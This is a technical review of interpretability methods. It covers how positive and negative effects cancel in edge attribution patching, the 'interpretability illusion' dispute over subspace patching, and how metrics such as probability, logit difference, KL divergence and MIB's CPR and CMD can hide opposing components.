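| Connection | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100 | −100 | 0 | 200 |
| B | +1 | +3 | +4 | 4 |
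| C | −10 | +12 | +2 | 22 |

Connection A has by far the largest score in magnitude at each position, yet it ranks last by the sum. Ranking by absolute values reverses the order. The negative scores can also be spread over many positions. A connection with +100 at one token and scores totaling −99 across twenty others would sum to +1 and rank below B and C.

On IOI, effects could plausibly differ in sign between positions because the second mention of the repeated name triggers the heads that steer the name movers away from that name, while the first mention alone would not. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traces the credit for a prediction back to each input token. The first mention received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the second mention's credit was negative in three of them. These scores are for tokens,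 so they don't prove that any single connection changes sign between the two mentions.

### What the sum estimates

Summing over positions is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of patching a connection everywhere at once. Suppose the patch changes v's input by δ₁ at position 1, δ₂ at position 2 and so on, and the gradients there are g₁, g₂, …. If the metric were a straight-line function of these inputs, patching all n positions would change it by exactly

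δ₁·g₁ + δ₂·g₂ + … + δₙ·gₙ

This is the sum of the EAP scores. For connection A, it predicts that patching both positions together has no effect, which may well be true even though each position matters by itself.

Because a real model is nonlinear, the sum matches the effect of patching all positions only to first order. It omits the interactions between positions, which depend on second derivatives, like the interactions between two heads in the same layer. It also omits the curvature at each position.

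If v is an attention head, changes at different positions can interact directly, because the attention weights must sum to 1 and changing the key at one position alters the effect of a change at another. If the head is saturated on the clean run, every gradient can be close to zero even though patching all the positions would change the output a lot.

A variant called EAP-IG reduces the saturation problem. It averages the gradient over a series of inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, instead of using only the gradient on the clean prompt (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). EAP-IG still gives each position a signed score, so the scores can cancel when a researcher adds them.

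Patching the connections directly doesn't avoid cancellation either. To find their circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, an algorithm that patches a connection at every position and removes it if the model's output changes by less than a threshold. ACDC could therefore remove a connection whose effects at different positions offset each other.

### How much the ranking changes

Haklay and colleagues tested whether cancellation across positions affects which connections look important on IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked the connections by EAP score in two ways. For the first ranking, they added up the absolute scores over all positions and prompts. For the second, they added up the signed scores over the positions of each prompt, took the absolute value of each sum, and added those values over prompts. Both methods remove the signs before combining prompts, so cancellation between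 prompts can't explain a difference between the rankings. If a connection's scores have the same sign at every position within each prompt, both methods give it the same total.

As a control, they applied the same method to three subsets of the data and compared the resulting rankings.

| Connections compared | Lists that differ, between methods | Lists that differ, between data subsets | Rank correlation, between methods | Rank correlation, between data subsets |
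|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0.831 | 0.991 |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 0.877 | 0.992 |

The top 1% of the 32,491 connections contains about 325. Allowing scores to cancel replaces about 56 of these, compared with about 13 when the data changes. The disagreement is greatest among the top-ranked connections, which researchers are most likely to study.

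The 17.1% is not the share of connections whose effects cancel. A connection near the bottom of the list can drop out after losing a small part of its score, while one near the top can lose half and stay. If every connection lost the same fraction, the ranking wouldn't change. The experiment shows that cancellation affects some connections much more than others, but not that it reduces many of them to nearly zero.

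The same study describes an opposite error, in which small effects at many positions outrank a large effect at one:

| Connection | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum | Largest single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| F | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

D has the largest single score but the smallest sum. Taking absolute values doesn't change this, because none of the scores is negative. Haklay and colleagues measured this effect on IOI by comparing the ranking by absolute sums with a ranking by only the largest absolute score in each prompt. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% in the control.

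They call this overestimation, but whether it is an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. If effects add, patching E everywhere changes the metric more than patching D everywhere. D is the better choice for a researcher who wants to find a single place where the model does something important, so no single number per connection can serve both purposes.

### Scoring each position separately

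Haklay and colleagues therefore developed position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which keeps a separate score for each connection at each position. The Mamba study had already done this for connections within a position, in a model that isn't a transformer. PEAP also covers connections between positions, which run through the values, keys and queries of attention heads. It scores each of these connections in three steps:

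1. Replace one value, key or query vector with its corrupted version.
2. Recompute the head's output at the receiving position, including the softmax.
3. Multiply the change in that output by the gradient of the metric there.

The first two steps are exact, so the score includes how the head redistributes its attention. Only the effect of the head's output on the rest of the model is a linear estimate.

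GPT-2 small has about 593,000 connections for the average IOI prompt when each position has its own connections and the new ones between positions are included. This is 18 times as many as before. To build a circuit, the program starts from the logits at the final token and repeatedly adds the connection with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far. Once the circuit reaches the chosen size, the program discards any part with no path from the input.

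Combining scores from prompts of different lengths requires a way to match their positions. Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides every prompt in a dataset into the same labelled spans in the same order. In sentences about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" would both fill the subject span. They add up the scores within each span and average the sums over prompts.

Either a person or a language model can write the schema. In the automated version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes spans from 15 sample prompts and then applies them to the whole dataset. It can also receive a mask marking the tokens to which the studied model's output is most sensitive, so that those tokens get their own spans.

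The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, which is a problem even for IOI, where either the correct name or the repeated name can come first. Haklay and colleagues treated the two orders as separate datasets, because a shared schema would have to put both names in one span and mix their signals. Any span with several tokens is still a coarse unit, and scores inside it can cancel. Scores can also cancel when averaged over prompts, so *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a later application of PEAP, adds a correction for prompt pairs that change the answer in opposite directions.

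### What position-aware circuits gained

Haklay and colleagues judged a circuit by ablating every connection outside it and checking how often the model's top prediction stayed the same. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 others to test it. When GPT-2 small had to complete a date range with a later year, position-aware circuits had "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges" than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Position-aware circuits also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender bias test in Llama-3-8B. The paper reports these gains only as curves. Schemas that Claude wrote with the mask worked about as well as those written by people.

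Part of the reduction in size follows from how the circuits are defined. An ordinary circuit must include a connection at every token position or at none. The date prompts have 12 tokens, so if a connection is needed at one position, the circuit must also include it at the other 11. That could account for roughly one order of magnitude of the reduction, but not several.

The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding cancellation, because PEAP also avoids overestimation, adds connections between positions and leaves out positions where a connection does nothing. In the date task without the mask, Claude put all four digits of the first year in one span, and small circuits were less faithful than with schemas that split the year in two. The wider span did worse because it made the circuit include useless connections, not because of cancellation. The clean and corrupted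 prompts (1741 and 1701, for example) have the same first two digits, so all scores at the token for those digits are zero and there is nothing to cancel.

The bias test hints at opposing effects inside the circuits. It uses sentences in which Llama-3-8B links a pronoun to the wrong profession because of a gender stereotype. Small circuits often chose the right profession, and the biased answer returned as the circuits grew. This pattern was stronger when the method distinguished token positions. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components influence both answers, but they did not examine individual components.

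### A task where little cancels

In five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found much less cancellation across positions than one might expect from the IOI rankings. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the sixth. The corrupted prompts replace the repeated five words with random ones. The researchers scored each connection at each position with EAP-IG. When they added the signed scores over positions, only 7% to 13% of the total absolute score cancelled.

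This result doesn't contradict the 17.1%, because a total can stay high while the top of the ranking changes. Suppose that 100 connections have an absolute score of 10 each and the next 17 have a score of 9. If 17 of the first 100 lose half their score to cancellation and no other connection loses anything, then

retained share = (83 × 10 + 17 × 5 + 17 × 9) / (100 × 10 + 17 × 9) = 1,068 / 1,153 ≈ 93%

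The 17 connections that lost half their score now rank below the 17 that started with a score of 9, so 17% of the top 100 changes. If every connection lost half its score, the ranking would not change at all.

The copying task also leaves less room for cancellation. The clean and corrupted prompts are identical until the repeated words begin, so only five positions can have a nonzero score. The last of these, where the model makes its prediction, has between 64% and 74% of the absolute score. If every connection divided its score this way, the retained share would average 64% to 74% even if the signs were random. If each connection instead had most of its score at one position, but that position varied between connections, little would cancel whatever the signs. The IOI prompts that Haklay and colleagues used replace all three names, so scores can be nonzero at every position from the first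 name onwards.

The two studies differ in other ways that could matter. One used GPT-2 small and EAP, and the other used Pythia and EAP-IG. Bayat Makou and colleagues also used one score per connection and position for each run. If they averaged over prompts to get that score, their total would leave out effects that cancel across prompts.

No published comparison separates these explanations. Haklay and colleagues don't report how much of the total absolute score remains after cancellation on IOI, and Bayat Makou and colleagues don't report how much the top of their ranking changes when scores can cancel. Either group could compute both figures from its own positional scores. Both results also rely on gradient estimates, and neither group checked the opposite signs by patching individual connections at one position at a time.

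## Can an effect found inside a null unit be an artefact?

Unlike heads, layers and token positions, which exist before an experiment begins, directions in a layer's activations can be picked for the experiment. Some of these directions can have an effect even if patching the whole layer has none. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small on IOI. They argue that patching along it activates a route the model doesn't normally use, so the effect is an "interpretability illusion".

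A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the space of a component's activations. Patching along v changes only how far the activation extends in that direction. If the current run has activation a and the saved run has a′, then

patched activation = a + [(a′ − a) · v] v

Several directions together span a subspace, and a researcher can patch a subspace in the same way.

### How a direction can have an effect when the layer has none

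Let n and r be two perpendicular directions in a layer. The two inputs differ by d along n, but n affects nothing later in the model. Later components do depend on r, but both inputs have the same value along it. Makelov and colleagues call n causally disconnected and r dormant. Patching along either direction alone therefore doesn't change the output.

A researcher could instead patch along the sum or the difference of the two, scaled to length 1. The inputs differ by d/√2 along each of these, and multiplying by the vector itself brings in another factor of 1/√2:

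- patching along (n + r)/√2 adds (d/2)n + (d/2)r
- patching along (n − r)/√2 adds (d/2)n − (d/2)r
- patching along both adds dn

The first patch moves r by d/2, the second moves it by −d/2, and together they leave r unchanged. If the logit difference changes by g for each unit of r, the separate effects are gd/2 and −gd/2, the joint effect is zero, and the retained share is 0.

This cancellation depends entirely on how the researcher divides the plane. If the members are n and r, both effects are zero and nothing cancels. If the first member is at an angle α from n and the second is perpendicular to the first, the effects are gd sin α cos α and −gd sin α cos α. Their magnitude grows from zero at 0° to its maximum at 45°, although the model and the inputs haven't changed.

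Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs its own input. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives:

| What is patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
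| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of the first two directions | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Difference of the first two directions | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| First two values together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the sum has the same effect on the output as patching the value that carries the signal. But it works by setting the second value to 2, and that value is 0 for every real input.

### The layer 8 MLP on IOI

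The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers and the name movers themselves. Part of the steering signal is the repeated name's position, first or second. To isolate this position signal, Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same sentence with the first two names swapped. "Mary" is the right answer to both, so a patch that carries over the position signal should make the model favour "John".

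They found directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction along which patching changes the output as intended. They then tested these directions on names and a sentence template that the search had not used.

| What is patched at the final token | Fall in the logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
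| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part that the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the right answer, but patching one learned direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. If effects add, the other 3,071 dimensions must contribute −54.7%. If we treat those dimensions as one member and the learned direction as another, the retained share is 8%, which looks like strong cancellation.

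The decomposition of the learned direction suggests that its effect is an artefact. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the output. The part of the learned direction in these dimensions has length 0.65 and the remaining part has length 0.75, close to the equal mixture that maximises the effect in the derivation. The part that doesn't affect the output also separates the two name orders much better than the part that does.

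Patching along the readable part alone has an effect of 13.5%, so that part isn't completely dormant. That patch used a vector rescaled to length 1, so the readable part accounts for about 8 percentage points (0.75² × 13.5%) of the original 46.7%. On this linear estimate, the other 39 points come from differences between the inputs that the output matrix would normally discard.

Makelov and colleagues also checked what the MLP writes to the residual stream along the direction that steers the name movers. This output depends only weakly on the order of the names in the normal run, but strongly after the patch.

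Using more dimensions did not remove the problem. Patching a learned 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%. The effect fell to 17% after splitting each direction into an ignored and a readable part and patching the 200-dimensional subspace containing both. In the residual stream, the effect of a 100-dimensional subspace stayed about as large after the same expansion (190% and 200%).

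In another experiment, they trained a direction on an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output was as large as the real MLP's. They kept the real MLP's output and added only the change that patching caused in the random MLP's output. This direction lowered the logit difference even more than the one trained on the real MLP. A direction with a large effect therefore doesn't show that training gave the layer any role in the task. To produce such an effect, the random layer only needs to preserve the difference between the inputs and be able to write to the residual stream.

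### Factual recall

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 40 pairs of facts from eight relations. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it from one prompt into the other would make the model give the first prompt's answer, such as "Rome" instead of "Paris" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Patching along these directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

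These results are also relevant to ROME, a model-editing method that rewrites a fact by adding the product of two vectors to one MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with an intervention along one direction, although they had to let the direction vector's length differ from 1. Without the ignored part, the intervention never raised the probability of the new answer by as much as 0.001.

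Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME can rewrite a fact in layers that don't appear to store it. A dormant route would explain this, since the edit can create a path to the new answer in a layer that didn't help recall the old one. This isn't a flaw in an editing method, which is meant to change the model, but it means that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

### Tests for a dormant route

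The most direct test is to remove the ignored part of a direction. If the effect mostly survives, it doesn't depend on differences that the model discards. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found no direction that all later components ignore, so they kept the part that the three name movers' queries can read. The effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

They also checked whether any component normally writes to the direction they had found in the residual stream. The heads that steer the name movers were the only heads whose output along that direction differed between the two name orders. The direction was also similar to the one the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. These checks connect the direction to components that produce the signal and components that use it, which can't be established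 from an effect on the output alone.

Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which must carry everything passed along at a token, and checking more than the final effect. But a direction can combine unrelated parts without using anything that the model ignores. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes cases in which the part that distinguishes the inputs may encode a real feature that the model doesn't use for the task. Removing ignored directions would leave this part in place.

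Another safeguard is to choose subspaces without looking at their effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations so that the parts depend on each other as little as possible. It argues that this method would not return the illusory split, because the two halves are highly dependent. In the derivation above, they are perfectly dependent, because the inputs always differ by the same amount along the sum and along the difference.

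### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) don't dispute the main measurements on IOI. Their replication gave similar figures, with 70% of predictions matching the intended change for a direction in the residual stream and 4% for one in the MLP. They object to calling the result an illusion, and regard it as a fact about how the network represents information.

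The main counterexample applies the removal test to the toy network's third hidden value, which everyone agrees actually carries the signal. The part of this value's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector keeps only 20% of the effect. The test therefore seems to reject a correct explanation.

The 20% figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace that the readable part spans, which requires rescaling the vector to length 1. Patching the toy network from 5 into 1 with the rescaled vector gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the patch keeps the whole effect. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but this calculation shows no illusion.

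The test still can't separate good from bad directions in this network. The output is a single number, so only one direction affects it. The readable parts of the illusory and accepted directions both lie along that direction, so they are identical once scaled to length 1, and both pass. Without that scaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the accepted one 20%. This is much less of a problem for a real MLP, whose output has 768 dimensions.

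Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% of changed predictions as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warn that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can mean very little. For example, if the probability of the right answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the prediction stays the same. On IOI, however, the logit difference starts at about 3.3, so a 46.7% fall is about 1.5 logits and cuts the odds in favour of the right name by a factor of almost five.

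Counting changed predictions can also miss components that matter. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each head of layer 8 separately, every head scored about 0%, including 8.6 and 8.10, two of the steering heads, whose removal from the full set of heads caused the largest drops. Makelov and colleagues similarly note that four heads write the position signal, so one component can contribute a lot without changing the prediction by itself.

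The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could make a model give one particular answer, and doubt that these directions would work for other facts. The IOI experiment avoids this problem by testing on new names and a new template, so it is better evidence that a direction can generalise and still depend on a dormant route.

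Wu and colleagues also rotate the toy network's hidden layer so that the illusory direction becomes one of its axes. In the rotated coordinates, the network computes x − x + x, with two paths that cancel and one that carries the signal, whereas in the original coordinates it computes 0 + 0 + x. Both descriptions give the right output for every input, so we can't tell from the output which is correct.

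Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two subspaces with real but opposite effects, and that they have no general definition of a true explanation. They consider this cancellation less likely than an artefact for three reasons. First, they found such directions even with random weights. Second, strong features that cancel almost exactly should be uncommon. Third, their argument implies that illusory directions exist in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, whereas circuits usually involve only a few of those layers. The first reason is the most persuasive, because random weights have had no training that could balance the two halves against each other.

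Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the peer-reviewed version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version keeps the term "interpretability illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

### Why a null unit almost always contains such directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general account that doesn't need a direction the model ignores. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output score. To first order,

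effect of patching everything = w · Δ

effect of patching along v = (w · v)(v · Δ)

The effects along any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching everything. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions together have a negative effect. Over all directions, the largest and smallest effects for one pair of inputs are

½(w · Δ ± |w||Δ|)

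If patching the whole unit has no effect, these become +½|w||Δ| and −½|w||Δ|. A null unit must therefore contain directions with opposite effects unless the two activations are identical or the gradient is zero, so finding such a direction is not evidence that the model uses it.

In practice, the same direction is used for many pairs of inputs, which limits its average effect. But the directions' average effects still add up to the average effect of patching everything. If that total is zero, either every direction has an average effect of zero or some have positive effects and others negative.

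The training objective determines which of these directions a search finds. At the last residual stream state before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Yet when Tanyel and Ayvaz used DAS with its usual objective, which rewards a larger effect, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than this on almost all tasks. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. They tested 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input.

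Inside the network, patching a direction trained with the usual objective had a larger effect than patching the whole state at most sites, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect. These sites are all in the residual stream, so working there doesn't remove the problem. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction shows a milder form of it. Its effect was 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream, so if effects add, the rest of the stream must contribute about −17%.

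### Heads, neurons and learned features

The algebra alone can't distinguish these directions from two opposing heads. Suppose heads A and B are equally active on every prompt of a task, and A writes a vector u to the residual stream while B writes −u. Their joint activity varies between prompts, but their contributions cancel in the layer's output, so the joint activity is disconnected. A difference in their activity would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Patching either head alone has the same effect as patching along the sum or difference of the disconnected and dormant directions in the derivation.

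Evidence from outside the patching experiment shows that the heads' opposition is real. Each head has its own trained weights, and the architecture fixes the boundary between heads before anyone measures an effect. Heads also vary separately in normal use. The negative head 10.7, for example, suppresses copied words throughout ordinary web text, and its weights show the same behaviour without any patching. If two heads varied together on all text, there would be much less reason to describe them as opposing each other rather than as a pair that does nothing.

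Neurons are similar to heads in this respect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching a neuron is the same as patching a subspace along that neuron's axis. But the architecture fixes this axis, because each neuron has its own input and output weights and the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. In the toy network, patching the first two hidden values one at a time has no effect, so there are no effects to cancel.

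Neurons are still weaker evidence than heads when a researcher selects them by their effects, because some of the 3,072 in a layer may look important only on the prompts used to choose them. Measuring the selected neurons again on new prompts would correct for this. As with heads, though, opposite signs alone would not show that the opposition serves a purpose.

Learned features fall between neurons and directions found by DAS. They depend on the size, data and training run of the network that finds them. Researchers usually train that network to reconstruct the activations from a few features at a time and don't reward a larger patching effect, so the incentive that Tanyel and Ayvaz identified is absent. A feature can still combine information the model uses with information it doesn't use.

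Features also need not be perpendicular, so adding their effects can count the same part of an activation more than once. If two features point in the same direction, each is assigned the full effect of that direction, and their sum is twice the actual effect. A retained share calculated from such features can be wrong even in a linear model. Evidence that two features really oppose each other would have to include ordinary text in which each is active without the other, and earlier components that write to each one separately.

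## Which metrics and scoring rules hide opposite signs?

In a patching experiment, the way the researcher scores the output can hide the fact that two heads oppose each other. The same problem affects tests of whole circuits and the programs that search for circuits.

### Probability has a floor

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda denoised each head of GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts. They corrupted the prompts by replacing the second mention of the repeated name with the other name, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They detected both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, when they measured the logit difference, but only 10.7 when they measured the probability of the correct name.

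The model gave the right name an average probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a harmful head had to score −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean, to be detected. That required removing 90% of the 0.03. Head 11.10 removed almost three-quarters of it, and its score of −0.022 fell short of the threshold. When the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, the right name started at a probability of only 0.0005. Neither negative head could then be detected using probability, but both were still detected using the logit difference.

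When the right name starts with a low probability, that probability has much more room to rise than to fall. Suppose it starts at 0.03, and denoising one head raises the name's logit by 1.5 while denoising another lowers it by 1.5. The first head raises the probability by 0.092 and the second lowers it by 0.023, so the helpful head looks four times as important. A retained share calculated from these probabilities is 60%, even though the two heads cancel completely when denoised together.

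Noising avoids the floor on IOI because the correct name has an average probability of 49% on clean prompts, so it can rise or fall. But if a model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, noising a harmful head can raise that probability by at most 0.01.

Another way to avoid the floor is to corrupt the prompt less thoroughly. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the vector of the repeated name instead of swapping the name, the right name kept a probability of 0.13, and every metric found both negative heads. But the noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps detect the repetition. The head mostly stopped attending to the first mention of the name as it usually does, probably because such an early head reads the noised vector directly. A poor corruption can therefore create an opposing member that doesn't exist in normal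 use. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names where possible and generally avoiding probability as a metric.

### The logit difference still gives a net figure

The logit difference has no floor, so it shows helpful and harmful effects at full size. But for a coarse unit, it gives only the net effect of all the unit's members.

Logit difference also combines two effects within each component, since it subtracts the change in the wrong answer's logit from the change in the right one's. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can produce false positives. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens its predictions will lower the wrong answer's logit and appear to help. They advise checking the two answers separately. In a study of cancellation, such damage could give a useless head a positive effect that seems to offset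 another head's negative effect.

### When KL divergence exposes a cancelled unit

Conmy and colleagues proposed in 2023 to score patches by the KL divergence between the model's normal and patched predictions. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this score penalises changes in either direction, but also counts changes unrelated to the task.

Suppose that noising a unit changes the logit of each word by some amount c, which can differ between words. For small changes,

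KL divergence ≈ ½ × (variance of c across words, weighted by their clean probabilities)

The divergence is zero if c is the same for every word, because the predictions then stay the same. So whether the divergence reveals a cancelled unit depends on how the unit's members affect all the words in the vocabulary.

In an invented example, the clean run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.49, "John" 0.015 and all other words together 0.495. Head A raises the logit of "Mary" by 1, head B lowers it by 1, and head C raises the logit of "John" by 1.

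| Heads noised | Change in the logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.119 |
| B | +1 | 0.121 |
| C | +1 | 0.005 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.120 |

Noising A and C together lowers the logits of both names relative to every other word. The logit difference between the names does not change, but the KL divergence is as large as for A alone. Heads A and B cancel on every word, so noising them together leaves the output unchanged, and no metric based on the output can detect their effects.

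Heads 10.0 and 10.7 resemble A and B more than A and C, because both act mainly on the correct name. KL divergence would reveal them only to the extent that their effects on other words differ.

KL divergence has a clearer advantage when a unit helps on some prompts and hurts on others. It is never negative, so opposite effects on different prompts can't cancel in the average. But it is insensitive to small changes, because making a logit change ten times smaller makes the divergence about a hundred times smaller. If A and B left a net effect of 0.1 logits on "Mary", the divergence would be only about 0.001. KL divergence also doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, so a researcher who finds a divergence still needs the logit difference to tell which members help.

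### Circuits that leave out both signs

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking how close the score stays to the full model's. This test treats the rest of the model as one very coarse unit. If the score barely changes, the ablated components may be unimportant, or their effects may cancel.

Wang and colleagues ran this test on two circuits for IOI. The full model's logit difference was 3.56, and their 26-head circuit differed from it by 0.46, or 13%. A simpler 13-head circuit, which left out the two negative heads, the eight backup heads and three of the heads that detect the repeated name, differed by only 0.1.

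The 26-head circuit scores 3.10, and the simpler one scores either 3.46 or 3.66. Adding the other 13 heads lowers the score by 0.36 or 0.56, although two of them have some of the strongest direct effects on the task. This is probably because both circuits lack some helpful components, and in the simpler circuit, leaving out the negative heads as well offsets that loss.

How far this can go is easiest to see with six invented components whose effects add:

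+2.0, −1.8, +1.5, −1.0, +1.0, +0.8

The full score is 2.5. A circuit containing only the +1.5 and +1.0 components also scores 2.5, so it passes the test perfectly even though it leaves out the most helpful component and both harmful ones. Any circuit will match the full model if the help it leaves out equals the harm it leaves out. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how to judge circuits when there are negative components as an unsolved problem.

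Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the average logit differences F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit should give a small value for every choice of K. For example, when the name movers are removed, self-repair limits the loss to 5% in the full model, but the simpler circuit has neither the backup heads nor the negative heads, so nothing in it makes up for the loss.

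The simpler circuit failed the completeness test with both random sets of heads and whole classes of heads, while the 26-head circuit passed with these sets. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues also searched for damaging ones by adding heads to K one at a time. For the 26-head circuit, this search found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. The results for the simpler circuit were similarly bad. Including the negative and backup heads therefore fixed some failures but did not make the circuit complete.

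The completeness test can't detect the kind of cancellation in the invented example. If all effects add, removing K changes the circuit's score and the full model's score by the same amount, so the incompleteness equals the original difference between them whatever K is. For the two-component circuit, it would always be zero. The test can expose missing heads that respond when others are removed, as backup and negative heads do, but not missing components that cancel each other and don't respond.

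### Ranking by signed or absolute score

Automatic methods such as edge attribution patching score every connection in the model, and a program then selects connections for the circuit. If a positive score means a connection helps the right answer, ranking by signed score puts harmful connections last. Ranking by absolute score puts the strongest connections first, whatever their sign.

Treating the six invented components as connections, and ignoring errors in the scores, the two rankings give circuits with the following shares of the full score:

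| Connections kept | Ranked by signed score | Ranked by absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 140% | 8% |
| 3 | 180% | 68% |
| 4 | 212% | 28% |
| 5 | 172% | 68% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that researchers have used one word, faithfulness, for two different goals. Some want the components that make a model good at a task, and others want every component that affects the task, including harmful ones. The benchmark has a separate measure for each goal. Both start from

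f = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f over circuit sizes from zero to the whole model, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average of |1 − f|, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues estimate both from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The benchmark's code ranks connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

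In the invented example, a simple average over the six sizes gives signed ranking a CPR of 1.47 and a CMD of 0.54, and absolute ranking a CPR of 0.59 and a CMD of 0.41. Signed ranking does better on CPR, where higher is better, and absolute ranking does better on CMD, where lower is better.

Real models also produce circuits that overshoot. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports baseline CPRs on IOI of 2.49 for GPT-2 small, 2.27 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 5.62 for Gemma-2 2B. On average, Gemma's circuits favour the right name more than five times as strongly as the full model does. This is evidence that models larger and newer than GPT-2 small also contain connections that work against the right name. The excess varies by task, and Qwen's CPR on multiple-choice questions was only 1.06. These figures don't show whether the opposing connections belong to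 the same layer or head, so we can't infer from them how often effects cancel inside coarse units.

CMD is supposed to reward methods that find harmful components, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that it can penalize them, because a method that correctly identifies a strong negative component will include it early, which lowers f and worsens the CMD. In the example above, the −1.8 connection is the second-strongest, and adding it second cuts the circuit's score from 80% to 8%. A two-connection circuit of +1.5 and +1.0 would have a perfect score.

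The objection holds for small circuits. CMD measures how well a circuit matches the model's net score, and a circuit can match that score without the strongest connections. Averaging over many circuit sizes makes it harder to do well because positive and negative effects happen to balance at one size, but they could still balance at several. Researchers still use CMD, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports it for Llama 3.1.

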